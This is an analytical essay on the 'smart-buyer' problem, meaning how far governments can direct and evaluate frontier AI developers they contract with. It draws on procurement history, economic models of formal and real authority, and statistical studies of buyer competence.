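# The smart-buyer problem in government direction of frontier AI developers

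## What the smart-buyer problem is

The smart-buyer problem is the difficulty governments have in controlling technical work they pay others to do. A government body is a smart buyer if it knows what to buy, whom to buy it from and whether it got what it paid for. Most writing on the problem concerns weapons, spacecraft, nuclear plants and large computer systems. The problem now also applies to frontier AI, because a few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose models.

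Suppose a government and one of these companies agree to build a model that finds security flaws in the software that runs power grids. An official signs the agreement and has the right to cancel it. The company's engineers choose the training data, know where the model fails and can estimate how hard any change would be. If the two sides disagree about whether the model is ready, the official has the authority to decide but needs the engineers' knowledge to decide well. Whether the official directs the project in practice, and not only in law, depends on how much of the engineers' reasoning the official can check.

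### How governments came to buy research

The Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report, puts US government spending on research and development at about $100 million a year before the Second World War, about $1.1 billion in fiscal year 1950 and an expected $12.4 billion in 1963. As spending rose, the share of the work done by federal employees fell, until about 80 percent of the money went to companies, universities and other outside bodies. The GAO, Congress's audit office, expected a total of $17.3 billion for 1969, with roughly the same split (*Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors*, 1969).

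Military strength had come to depend on getting new weapons into service quickly, and private firms could assemble people and equipment faster than a civil service could, so officials had good reason to buy from them. But the firms that grew up on this work were unusually dependent on military sales. In 1958 these sales made up 99.2 percent of the business of the Martin Company, an aircraft maker, compared with 5 percent of General Motors'. They competed hard for research contracts because the research gave them the know-how and inside position to win the production orders that followed.

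A contract is a legally binding promise to deliver goods or work in return for payment. To award one, a government agency publishes a solicitation describing what it wants, companies reply with offers, and agency staff evaluate the offers (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The company that signs with the agency is the prime contractor. It can hire subcontractors, who answer to it and not to the agency. Within the government, a program office manages the project and its technical content, a contracting office negotiates and signs the contract, and a budget office controls the money.

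Under a fixed-price contract, the company bears the risk that the work will cost more than expected. But in research nobody can state the objectives precisely or estimate the costs well beforehand, so agencies in 1962 mostly used cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, under which the government repaid the company's costs and added a set fee. These contracts gave managers little reason to economize and left government staff to judge whether the work was worth its cost.

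Project Apollo shows the resulting division of labor. With a few exceptions, contractors built the flight hardware, while NASA's own scientists and engineers planned the program, wrote the guidelines, ran the competitions for contracts and oversaw the contractors. The history reproduced in American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* raises the question of how anyone could oversee engineers without matching their professional competence.

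### The Bell Report's warning

President Kennedy had asked Bell in July 1961 to review the government's use of research contracts. Bell signed the resulting report with the secretary of defense, the president's science adviser, and the heads of NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Civil Service Commission and the National Science Foundation. Their staff drew on questionnaires from 10 agencies and 71 laboratories, universities and contractors, and on interviews at 28 sites.

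The signers wanted large-scale contracting to continue, but they thought no contractor should ever perform a few functions: deciding what work to do, when, by whom and at what cost, then supervising it and judging the results. To keep those functions in practice as well as on paper, agencies needed enough competence of their own that, as the Bureau of the Budget wrote, "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking." Advice can become decisionmaking even when everyone acts in good faith. A manager who cannot follow a technical question asks a contractor for advice, cannot evaluate the answer, and adopts it, so the contractor has made the decision that the manager signs. The signers thought contract employees in the Defense Department had in some instances come close to exercising the functions of top officials.

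They also described how an agency gets into this position without choosing it. Each contract may be sensible on its own, but together they weaken the agency's ability to manage any of them. Good people left government laboratories because contractors paid better, offered better facilities and often got the more interesting assignments. The laboratories got routine work and the added chore of evaluating a growing number of contractors. Nobody had to fix the laboratories, because an agency could always buy what they did badly.

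As remedies, the signers wanted government laboratories to get significant and challenging work, and laboratory directors to have more say over staff and budgets, including some money for projects of their own choosing. They asked for federal pay comparable with private pay, especially in the senior grades. They also wanted scientists already in government to go back to university for about an academic year every decade, because their knowledge went out of date. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, approved the report and singled out the pay reform, which he urged Congress to pass that session.

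The signers also proposed ways for the government to be a "sophisticated buyer". Agencies often invited companies to propose a new missile or aircraft before anyone had worked out usable specifications, so the companies ran expensive studies and passed most of the cost on to the government. The signers wanted agencies to do feasibility studies first and to take responsibility for the early decisions. They acknowledged that the government did not yet know enough about how to tell competent research from incompetent research. They observed that officials who lack technical criteria tend to check instead whether the contractor followed administrative and fiscal procedures.

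The report is good evidence of what senior officials saw and feared in 1962. The signers were experienced, and several of them were admitting to weaknesses in their own agencies. The report is much weaker evidence of how far in-house competence improves results, because the signers ran the agencies that would gain from higher pay and better laboratories, and they did not compare projects under technically strong managers with projects under weak ones.

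In a contemporary review, the Defense Science Board (1962), which advised the Pentagon, endorsed most of the remedies and agreed that government laboratories should be able to serve as a sophisticated buyer. But it worried that "effective technical supervision" might gradually turn into telling contractors exactly what to do, which would stifle the creativity the government was paying for. This is a fair objection to close control, which is separate from competence. An official who understands the work may well interfere less, because they can tell which details matter.

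The government also has to decide which skills to keep in-house. According to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*, Bell told a congressional hearing in July 1962 that no analysis could settle this from the outside. He argued that officials learn which skills they need by doing development work, so the government should do some of the same work that it contracts out. On this view, the government needs to duplicate some of its contractors' work to know what it is buying.

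### Kettl's three questions

Thirty years later the argument had moved from laboratories to government as a whole. Reformers on the left and right wanted to hand public functions to private firms and let competition make the work efficient. In *Sharing power*, the political scientist Donald Kettl (1993) answered that the government had been doing this for decades, with less success than the advocates promised. One chapter of the book is about "the smart-buyer problem". According to *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's "Smart Buyer" Problem* (Vann, 2011), Kettl's complaint was that governments had not built the capacity to answer even the basic questions of contracting: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what they had bought.

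The last of these is often harder than it sounds. *Contracting Fairness* (Kettl 2016), testimony to a House subcommittee, gives the example of a company that carried out background checks on federal employees. Part of its pay depended on how many clearances it approved. Some of its staff falsified records, and the company certified investigations as complete when they were not. The government had a large number of files marked as finished and did not know what was in them. Kettl pointed out that private firms make the same mistake, citing the nearly 30 carmakers that had to recall vehicles over airbags from a single supplier, Takata.

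Kettl thought the problem was worst where competition is weak. Someone who knows fairly little about office chairs can still buy them well, because rival sellers, published prices and other customers' experience supply most of the needed information, and a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere. An agency has none of these advantages when it buys something that only one or two firms can make and nobody else wants. It has no market price to compare, and leaving the supplier may mean starting again from nothing, so it has to rely on its own knowledge. The Business of Government's *Federal Acquisition and Complex Contracting* describes such purchases as combining uncertainty about cost and performance with specialized investments that lock buyer and seller together.

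The case studies in Kettl's book range from routine federal services and a government telephone network to Superfund, the program for cleaning up toxic waste sites, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants, where Kettl found the extreme form of the problem. The government had more difficulty in less competitive markets. Kettl concluded that a government that cannot judge what it buys in such markets risks losing its sovereignty to its suppliers. The pattern suggests that weak competition makes the problem worse, but the cases with the fewest rival sellers were also among the hardest technically, and there are too few cases to separate the two causes. The distinction may not matter much for frontier AI, which is technically hard and has few rival sellers.

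Kettl attributes the problem both to a lack of expertise and to the fact that what one office knows may never reach another. Vann studied this second cause in five cases and found that program, contracting and budget offices each claim part of the purchase and follow different rules and habits. The government is therefore several buyers in such a deal, and an agency can employ people who understand a technology even when the person negotiating the contract does not.

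How much a buyer has to know is still disputed. Steven Kelman, another procurement scholar, argues that buying something takes different skills from making it. In a review of service contracts, GAO said an agency needs enough in-house capability to be "thoroughly in control" of its policy and management, and that making a decision means more than being the last person to sign.

British nuclear regulation has a more practical standard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects every company licensed to run a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for work that it contracts out. The company's own staff must know what work the site needs and why, specify it, supervise it, and review the results technically before accepting them. The company stays responsible for safety whoever does the work, so it cannot use its reliance on a contractor as a defense. The customer here is usually a company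 rather than a ministry, but it needs the same capability that Kettl wanted in government.

### Specify, evaluate, redirect

Applied to AI developers, Kettl's questions translate into three tasks that together make up directing a developer: specifying the work in advance, evaluating it on delivery, and redirecting it when aims or facts change.

Deciding what to buy means specifying what the model must do. In the power-grid project, asking for a model that is good at finding flaws leaves most of the requirements open. Someone has to state which software it must cover, how many false alarms the grid's engineers can tolerate, and whether the model may write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. An official who does not see why the last point matters will not raise it. The official could ask the company to draft the requirements, but then the company would be specifying its own job.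 GAO found something similar in the Defense Department around 1981, when contractors played a significant part in identifying the department's needs and former defense employees did much of the work.

For a frontier model, judging "what was bought" means evaluating the model. Suppose the company reports that the finished model catches nine out of ten flaws. If descriptions of those flaws were in the training data, the score may measure memory rather than skill. To find out, the government needs people who can collect unpublished flaws, run the model on them and interpret the results. Without them, officials are left confirming that a test report arrived on time, which is the substitution that Bell and the other signers complained of.

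The question of whom to buy from changes the most. In an ordinary market, a buyer's main leverage, both before and during the work, is the ability to choose among sellers. That leverage is weak when there are only a few frontier developers and the project is built around one company's model. The government must instead get what it wants by redirecting the developer it already has. Suppose tests halfway through the grid project show that the model has become far better at attacking systems than at repairing them. The government asks for different training, and the company replies that this would take four months and harm the model's other abilities. That may be true, or the company may not want to do it, and an official who cannot tell which has little choice but to accept the answer. Changes are expensive even when everyone is honest. The Bureau of the Budget noted in 1962 that changes to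 a system's design often became the justification for cost overruns.

The evidence on whether in-house expertise helps a government do these tasks better comes in several kinds, each with different weaknesses. Economic models show what follows if one side knows more than the other, but not how often their assumptions hold. Statistical studies can compare thousands of purchases, but most of those are far simpler than a frontier model. Accident investigators and auditors examine hard technical work much more closely, but investigators start from a disaster and auditors look for faults, so neither sees many of the projects that went well even though the buyer lacked expertise. The record on AI itself is the most relevant but also the shortest. Counting these sources like votes would be a mistake, because several could support the same conclusion for unrelated reasons.

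## Why a less informed buyer loses control, and when it does not

An official can hold every legal right over a project and still make few of its decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of how this happens. They separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and argued that real authority goes to whoever has the information. Most of their examples come from inside companies, such as executives who approve whatever a division proposes, but they note that a country's president also controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The model fits the power-grid project if the official is the boss and the company is the subordinate.

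### The authority model

The official and the company can carry out one of several options, such as different ways of training the AI model, or none. At first, neither can tell the options apart. At least one would turn out badly for the official and at least one for the company, so a side that knows nothing about the options does better to wait than to pick at random.

Both sides then investigate, and each learns either what every option is worth or nothing. The official succeeds with probability E and the company with probability e. The company then recommends an option, and the official decides.

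An official who has learned the values picks the best option for the government, which is worth B, and can ignore the recommendation. If only the company knows, it recommends its own favorite. With probability a, this is also the official's favorite. Otherwise, in the simplest version of the model, it is worth nothing to the government. The official cannot tell which is the case, but approval can only help, so the official approves. If neither side knows anything, nothing happens. Before the cost of investigating, the official can therefore expect

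E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

Suppose the company nearly always knows which option is best (e = 0.9) and wants the same one as the official half the time (a = 0.5). If the official has few technical staff and E is 0.1, the company in effect decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases. The official decides in 10 percent, and in the other 9 percent nobody knows enough to go ahead. The official expects 0.1B + 0.405B = 0.505B. If the government hires people who raise E to 0.6 but leaves the official's legal powers unchanged, the company decides in only 36 percent of cases and the official expects 0.6B + 0.18B = 0.78B.

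Aghion and Tirole also worked out what happens if the company has the right to decide. The company then follows its own favorite whenever it knows which that is, and takes the official's advice only when it does not. With the same numbers, and with both sides investigating as hard as before, the official can expect:

| Who has the right to decide | E = 0.1 | E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The official | 0.505B | 0.78B |
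| The company | 0.46B | 0.51B |

The extra expertise adds 0.275B if the official has the right to decide, but only 0.05B if the company has it. The right to decide adds 0.045B for an official who knows little and 0.27B for one who knows more. This is because the right to decide matters only when both sides know the options and disagree, which rarely happens when the official knows little. A government that hires excellent engineers but leaves the decisions to the company mostly gains the ability to give good advice.

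Several things can weaken an official's control without any change in the law. An official with many projects has less time to study each one. If a product will soon be obsolete, the official checks it briefly or not at all, because every week of checking uses up part of its useful life. This is a concern with AI models, which can fall behind within months. Control can also weaken when several offices share authority, as the program, contracting and budget offices did in Vann's cases. Each may leave the checking to the others, and if they want different things, the company may be able to play them off against each other.

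The company also has a reason to keep the official ignorant. If the official learns the values, the company gets its favorite only when the two agree, which happens with probability a. If the official learns nothing, the company gets its favorite whenever the company has found it, which happens with probability e. So a company with e = 0.9 and a = 0.5 does better if it withholds anything that would make the official's own investigation easier. A company is least likely to disclose voluntarily when it knows a lot and wants something different from the official, which is also when the official most needs disclosure.

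An uninformed official has one defense if the company's preferred plan could leave the government worse off than doing nothing, a possibility the basic model excludes. The official might refuse to approve anything until the company proves that its plan is not the harmful one. Aghion and Tirole point out that this works if the information is "hard", meaning that the official can verify it at no cost once the company hands it over. Evidence that a frontier model is safe is seldom hard in this sense, because judging it requires knowing which tests the company should have run and whether it ran them properly.

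### When knowing more backfires

The analysis so far has held the company's effort fixed, but that effort depends on how much the official knows. The company investigates because it hopes to get its favorite option, and an informed official takes that chance away. In the model, the company works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)·b, where E is the probability that the official is informed and decides alone, and b is the value of the favorite option to the company. If E is 60 percent, the company can benefit from its work in only 40 percent of cases.

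Aghion and Tirole give no figures for how far effort falls, so suppose, for illustration, that e always equals 1 − E. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 then cuts e from 0.9 to 0.4, and the official expects 0.68B, which is less than the 0.78B above but still more than 0.505B. If a is 0.9, however, the same change lowers what the official expects from 0.829B to 0.744B, because the company was already recommending what the government wanted nine times out of ten and closer supervision discouraged it from looking.

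A small gain in expertise can also be worse than none. With a = 0.5, an official who moves from E = 0.1 to E = 0.2 is worse off if the company's e falls from 0.9 to below about 0.76. An official who moves to E = 0.6 instead cannot end up worse off, because they expect at least 0.6B even if the company stops investigating. A few technical staff who occasionally overrule the company might therefore do more harm than good, while a strong team would not.

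This is a precise version of the Defense Science Board's 1962 worry that supervision would stifle contractors. The effect is probably weak for frontier developers. The company in the model investigates only because it hopes to get its way on this project, whereas a real developer has other customers and rivals and would study its AI models anyway. The effect should be stronger for work that only the government wants, such as adapting an AI model to the software of one country's power grid.

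Not every kind of checking puts the company's initiative at risk. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as cheating on taxes. In those models, more checking makes people behave better. An official who checks whether the company concealed a failed test is monitoring in this sense. The risk to initiative comes from second-guessing the company's choices, such as which training method to use.

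An official can limit that risk by earning a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. The official can also let the company go ahead without approval but keep the power to stop the work later. Because stopping the work later has drawbacks, the official will do it only when the stakes justify it, so the company keeps most of its reason to investigate. Both arrangements require an official who can tell what is important.

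### Contracts that leave things out

Some of what an official knows is useless because the official cannot prove it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled a government that can observe the quality of the work but cannot prove it in court. The contract fixes a price for a basic service and leaves much else open. The provider can look for ways to improve quality and for ways to cut costs, which lower quality, without breaking the contract.

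Suppose the company in the grid project could redesign its work to leave out a round of testing. The redesign would cost $5 million in staff time, save the company $10 million, and make the finished AI model worth $8 million less to the government. The two sides together would lose $3 million, but the company would go ahead because it would gain $5 million and would not bear the government's loss. Now suppose the company could develop an improvement that would cost it $6 million and be worth $10 million to the government. The contract does not mention the improvement, so the two sides would have to bargain over a price after the company had developed it. Hart and colleagues assume that they would split the gain equally. The company would then get $5 million for $6 million of work, so it does not develop the improvement.

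If the government ran the project with its own employees, they would need approval for the redesign, and the government would weigh the lost quality before deciding. But the employees would also need approval for improvements, and could expect at most half the gain, or less if the government could replace them and keep their ideas. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. In-house provision is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage to quality and new ideas matter little, or when employees have as much reason to innovate as a contractor.

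Hart and colleagues thought private companies should make weapons, because innovation matters a great deal there and the contract can state how the weapon must perform. They thought the opposite about foreign policy, because nobody can write down in advance what a foreign ministry will have to do, and a contractor could charge the government every time it changed its mind. Frontier AI resembles both. Innovation is as valuable as it is in weapons, but the government will often want changes that it could not have described when it signed the contract. The government would also have to wait for a clear breach before acting against a contractor, whereas Hart and colleagues note that it can fire a general on suspicion.

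Their main example is private prisons, and one case looks much like the withholding of information that Aghion and Tirole's model implies. A company called ESMOR ran an immigration detention center in New Jersey. The immigration service had officials on site, but according to its report on a riot there, ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them and encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the center. The service also did not do all it could to enforce the contract.

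In this model the government already has all the knowledge it could want, so hiring more experts would change nothing. Hart and colleagues also treat what a contract can cover as fixed. In practice, experts can add some aspects of quality to the contract. For example, an engineer who knows how AI models fail can write a test that both sides agree beforehand will show whether the work is good or bad. Hart and colleagues also assume that the provider has no other customer. A frontier developer has many, so it might hold out for more than half of any gain.

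### Regulators who learn from the company

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty 2017) considers the opposite case from Hart and colleagues, whose official knows everything. Here, almost everything the government knows comes from the firm. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate the firm. Only the firm understands what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about them only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wanted. This does not require bribery or favoritism, because the agency has only the firm's behavior to base its decision on.

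The firm also puts less into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns against the firm. A developer in that position might study a danger less thoroughly if regulators could see the results. In Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate, the subordinate holds back for much the same reason.

McCarty's interest in the problem went back to the debates over financial reform after the crisis of 2007, the subject of the earlier chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture*. The assumption that regulators have no independent source of knowledge fits banks well, since much of what matters is in the banks' own books, but it fits AI less well. A government that can run its own experiments on a developer's models, or hire people who used to build them, has a source that the agency in McCarty's model lacks. The result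 is best read as describing what happens if a government does not develop such a source.

### Does the buyer need to know how to make it?

Building such a source is expensive, and Steven Kelman argued that buyers may not need it. In *Remaking Federal Procurement*, he agreed with Kettl that the government must be a smart buyer, and he wanted agencies to treat contracting as a central skill. At the time, contracts took up 46 percent of the Defense Department's budget, 78 percent of NASA's and 94 percent of the Energy Department's. But Kelman argued that a government can buy computers or job training without knowing how to produce them. In his view, it has to write a sound business strategy with clear requirements and the right incentives, choose good suppliers, and manage the contract after signing. Government Executive's *Putting Contracting at the Core* (2001) made the same case to federal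 managers.

Kelman had run the government's procurement policy office from 1993 to 1997 and knew that purchases often fail for reasons unrelated to engineering. Agencies bought from the lowest bidder out of habit or ignored suppliers' past performance, and more engineers would not have fixed either problem. If good buying depends mainly on contracting skill, a government could buy frontier AI well with a modest technical staff and very good contract managers.

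Aircraft engines can test this, because engine makers buy many of their parts from specialists. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) found that deciding to buy a part is separate from deciding to stop understanding it. Companies whose products combine many technologies need to understand more than the parts they make themselves, because the technologies advance at different speeds and the parts affect one another in unpredictable ways.

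Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, followed three companies that together held about 90 percent of the market for large jet engines. The gearbox on the outside of an engine had relied on the same technology for some twenty years, and two of the companies had cut back their involvement in developing it and let their own knowledge lapse. In the 1990s they built much larger engines for the Boeing 777, and the gearbox began to interact with the rest of the engine in ways that neither they nor their suppliers could manage. Both had gearbox failures. A technical director at one of them told Prencipe, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" The third company, which used a supplier in its own industrial group and had kept investing in the technology, had no gearbox failures.

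The engine's control system is a better test of Kelman's argument. One of the three companies had always bought its controls from outside suppliers. When controls went from mechanical to digital in the 1980s, the company was slower than its rivals to anticipate the change and had trouble fitting the new systems to its engines. It built up its own understanding of digital electronics, partly through long-term partnerships with universities, and eventually caught up. It wrote the core software that governs the engine but still left the hardware to suppliers. Its engineers needed to understand how the components worked so that they could specify, assess and test them.

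So Kelman was right that a buyer can do without a factory. But the company could not specify or test the controls properly until it had studied the technology, so for complex products the buying skills Kelman describes include a good deal of engineering. The evidence is thin, covering two components at three companies, and the account of the history is disputed. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, objects that digital technology came in gradually during the period Brusoni and colleagues call mechanical, and rejects their explanation of why engine makers' ties to suppliers loosened. That criticism concerns the timing and causes of the change and offers no other explanation for the gearbox failures.

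*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) gives another example, from hard disk drives. Fujitsu bought many of its components from suppliers, as its competitors did, but kept researching the components and how they worked together. When a new kind of recording head changed how the parts interacted, Fujitsu made the transition more successfully than its competitors. For years before that, its research might have looked like a waste of money, because the connections between parts were stable and every company could buy parts without understanding them in depth.

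Frontier AI is a harder case than engines or disk drives. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but must test the finished model to find out what it can do. Testing may reveal abilities the developer did not plan, or show that an intended one is missing. An official cannot fully specify properties that the developer does not yet know about, but can specify which tests the developer must run, what results would be acceptable, and what happens if the results are bad. This is still the kind of specification Kelman had in mind, but writing it takes people who know how AI models fail.

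The maker's uncertainty also narrows the gap between the two sides. An aircraft company knows its design long before the government sees the plane, but a government team with early access to a newly trained AI model may learn about some of its abilities almost as soon as the developer does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, e is lower, so the official's knowledge is more useful because the company is less likely to have found a good option that the official could approve. With a = 0.5, raising E by 0.1 adds 0.055B if e is 0.9, and 0.085B if e is 0.3.

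Kelman's argument is weakest when the government wants to change course, because the government then does need to know something about how to produce what it is buying. If the company in the grid project says that retraining would take four months, a skilled contract manager can check whether the agreement allows the change and who must pay for it. But judging whether four months is a realistic estimate requires someone who has trained large AI models, or a second developer willing to give its own estimate.

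### When ignorance is cheap

A government does not need deep expertise for everything it buys from AI companies, because competition can help protect it when customers can judge the product. In Hart and colleagues' analysis, if customers buy directly, can judge quality and have many suppliers to choose from, each supplier has exactly the right incentives and the government does not need to know anything. They add that this works less well for hospitals than for schools, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has left out care to save money. A government that buys an ordinary AI assistant benefits from the judgment of millions of other users, who soon notice if it is bad at summarizing documents. Those users are much less likely to notice whether it can help someone attack a power grid, so competition gives the government little protection against that risk.

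Expertise is also less important when results are easy to measure. A city can see whether a company has collected the garbage, and Hart and colleagues think it should leave the job to private firms. Aghion and Tirole describe how General Electric's headquarters in the 1980s ran long-established businesses mainly through budgets and bonuses but stayed closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to tie to a bonus. A government might similarly pay an AI developer based on the share of known flaws its model finds, while government experts study whether the model can resist a clever attacker. Measuring the share of flaws found would still require someone to build a good test.

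If the two sides want the same thing, the official can safely approve what the company recommends. With a = 1 and e = 0.9, raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the official's expected benefit only from 0.91B to 0.96B, even if the company's effort does not fall. But the official has to know that their aims are aligned, and while both sides in the model know a, a real official has to estimate it, often from what the company says. A developer may sincerely want a safer grid and still disagree with the official about how long to delay a release.

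Shared aims do not help either if the supplier knows too little. One of the two engine makers whose gearboxes failed had made its supplier a partner that shared the program's risks and revenues, and their teams worked side by side. A government's own experts also do not always share its aims. Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Personnel is Policy*, a study of US rulemaking, that agency leaders often had to choose between politically aligned regulators and regulators who knew the subject, and tended to choose the latter.

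Finally, an official who understands little can still bargain well if the government can credibly threaten to leave. The Martin Company, with almost no business outside the military in 1958, could hardly have ignored such a threat, but a frontier developer with a large private business can. The threat also weakens as the agency comes to depend on one company's model. And leaving lets the official reject the whole project but not choose a better version of it. One way to keep the threat credible is to pay a second developer to do part of the same work. This costs more, but it gives the official another supplier and a set of results to compare, even if nobody in the agency can follow either company's reasoning.

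## What statistical studies find about competent buyers

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an official who knows more usually gets a better result, but the size of the gain depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a real agency. Several groups of economists have tried to estimate the gain using purchase records. Comparing capable agencies with weak ones, the obvious method, fails badly.

*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) used a yearly survey in which US federal employees rate the quality of their own unit's work. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, and the departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs had the lowest. In the table below, a contract with no cost overrun or delay would score 1, and one that cost a third more than planned would score 0.75 for cost.

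| Agency | Employees' rating | Cost score | Time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| NASA | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Veterans Affairs | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Justice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The agencies with the best ratings had the worst overruns, presumably because they buy more difficult things. Any study of buyers' competence has to control for the difficulty of the work.

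### Same goods, different prices

One solution is to look only at goods that are the same everywhere. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studies Russian government auctions from 2011 to 2016. It uses the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow product categories, and drops services and construction because their prices are hard to compare. This leaves 16 million purchases.

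In each purchase, a procurement officer worked with the organization that would use the goods, such as a school or hospital. Officers changed jobs often or served several organizations at once, so the average officer appears in the data with 5.2 organizations and the average organization with 4.8 officers. If a hospital starts paying less for the same bandages when a new officer takes over, and that officer's other clients also pay less than their neighbors, the officer is probably the reason. This inference holds as long as officers do not move to organizations that suit them unusually well, and there was no sign of this in the prices around each switch.

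Officers and organizations together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices, with roughly half due to each. Best and colleagues estimate that if the worst quarter of buyers performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would spend about 12 percent less, or $10 billion a year. Buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, renegotiations, poor-quality goods and other problems, so their lower prices did not simply reflect worse purchases. The 39 percent is corrected for differences that arise by chance, but the estimate has changed a lot since a 2017 draft, where it was 60 percent.

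The study defines an effective buyer as one who pays less, so it measures competence by results. Effective buyers set lower maximum prices and let more bidders into their auctions. Measures of corruption did not predict which buyers were effective. The officers mainly needed legal training, management experience and knowledge of procurement law, while the organizations wrote the technical documents. The officers' half of the effect therefore looks more like the contracting skill Kelman describes than knowledge of how the goods are made.

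Rules can make up for some of the difference between more and less effective buyers. For part of each year, Russia paid a winning bidder only 85 percent of its bid if it offered certain foreign goods and a rival offered domestic ones. Prices fell by 12 percent under the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7 percent under the most effective quarter. Best and colleagues explain that the less effective buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the rule gave local firms a reason to bid.

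### Deaths as a natural experiment

Services and construction are closer to what a government would buy from an AI developer, but no two contracts are quite alike. Decarolis and colleagues examined 122,533 service and construction contracts that US federal bureaus, the units within agencies, awarded between 2010 and 2015. Half were worth less than $87,000. They first compared bureaus in the same agency, adjusting for each contract's type, size and planned length. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. A bureau whose employees rated it one standard deviation higher did better on cost by only 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.02. The true value probably lies within two standard errors of an estimate, so this effect is real but tiny.

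Even within an agency, the best bureau may get the hardest jobs. To get around this, Decarolis and colleagues used employee deaths, which are mostly unrelated to how difficult a contract is. They recorded whether any bureau employee aged 49 or under who earned at least $50,000 had died, and whether any of the bureau's white-collar staff had died in the state where the contractor did the work.

Where a local employee had died, the bureau's rating was 0.14 standard deviations lower and its cost score was 0.06 lower. Dividing the unrounded drop in the cost score by the unrounded drop in the rating gives the effect of competence on cost, 0.47. When both kinds of death are included, a rise of one standard deviation in competence improves the cost score by 0.37 standard deviations (standard error 0.10) and the time score by 0.36 (0.09). This means that overruns fall by 29 percent and delays by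 23 percent. The number of renegotiations falls by 1.3 per contract (0.49), from an average of about 2.5. If every bureau matched NASA's Glenn Research Center, which is at the 90th percentile, the government would save $2.6 billion a year, or about a third of the overruns in the sample.

These figures are probably too high. The division is valid only if a death affects contracts only through the competence that the survey measures. But a vacancy can delay a contract even if the remaining staff are as competent as before, and if that explained half of the worsening in cost scores, the estimated effect of competence would fall by half. Bureaus with more staff are also more likely to lose somebody in any given year, and 91 percent of the contracts came from a bureau that had lost at least one younger, well-paid employee that year. The main estimates adjust for how much a bureau buys but not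 for how many people it employs, so they may partly reflect differences between large and small bureaus.

Comparing each bureau only with itself over time would remove much of that problem. When Decarolis and colleagues did this without using the deaths, the effect shrank and lost statistical significance. They point out that ratings hardly changed over six years, so there was little change to compare. They also note that another test, based on longer-run changes, agreed with their main result. They found no consistent link between competence and the number of bidders. It is reasonable to conclude that better bureaus have fewer overruns, but not to rely on the 29 percent figure.

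Competence mattered more in bureaus that awarded complex contracts and when the rules gave officials more discretion. Both conditions would apply to an agreement with a frontier AI developer.

### Engineers and the price of a road

Roads are a middle case, because resurfacing jobs are easy to compare but still need engineers to plan and supervise them. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed highway officials and contractors across the 50 US states and matched their answers to the cost of similar projects. States with one standard deviation more highway employees per resident had 16 percent lower costs. Costs per mile were almost 30 percent higher in states that rated their employees as "neither low nor high quality" than in states that rated them "moderately high quality". States that were more worried about the cost of consultants also paid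 more for roads.

Liscow and colleagues warn that correlation is not causation, and the staffing result looks weaker in their newer work. In Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, one more highway employee per thousand residents is associated with about 26 percent lower costs, but the standard error is about 16 points, so chance could explain the result. The association disappears when they also account for the number of bidders and the state's own cost estimate, although this leaves only 94 projects. They tested 79 survey answers against costs, and only a few links remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

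In the survey comments, one contractor said that outside inspectors "just show up and ask you if everything is correct" and then copy down the contractor's own quantities. Contractors have an interest in how strictly anyone inspects them, but in this account the state paid for an evaluation and received the seller's opinion of its own work, which is what the Bell Report's signers feared, on the scale of a single road.

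The stronger evidence comes from California, where Liscow and colleagues knew which state engineers ran each of about 1,700 projects. They measured an engineer's quality by whether the engineer earned more than others with the same job title in the same year. This measure mixes skill with experience, but pay follows a fixed schedule and does not depend directly on a project's cost. Roads cost 11 percent less per mile when the project head was one standard deviation better by this measure, with a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Managers tend to give experienced engineers the larger projects, which would normally make their advantage look smaller than it is.

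The engineer who supervised construction made no measurable difference to total cost (a 1 percent reduction, with a standard error of 4 percentage points). A preliminary analysis in the 2024 draft had suggested that replacing one of the most expensive construction engineers with a median one would save $220,000 per project. In the later analysis, better construction engineers still reduce overruns, but overruns are too small a part of total cost for this to matter much. By the time construction begins, the project head has approved the plans and run the competition, and most of the cost is settled.

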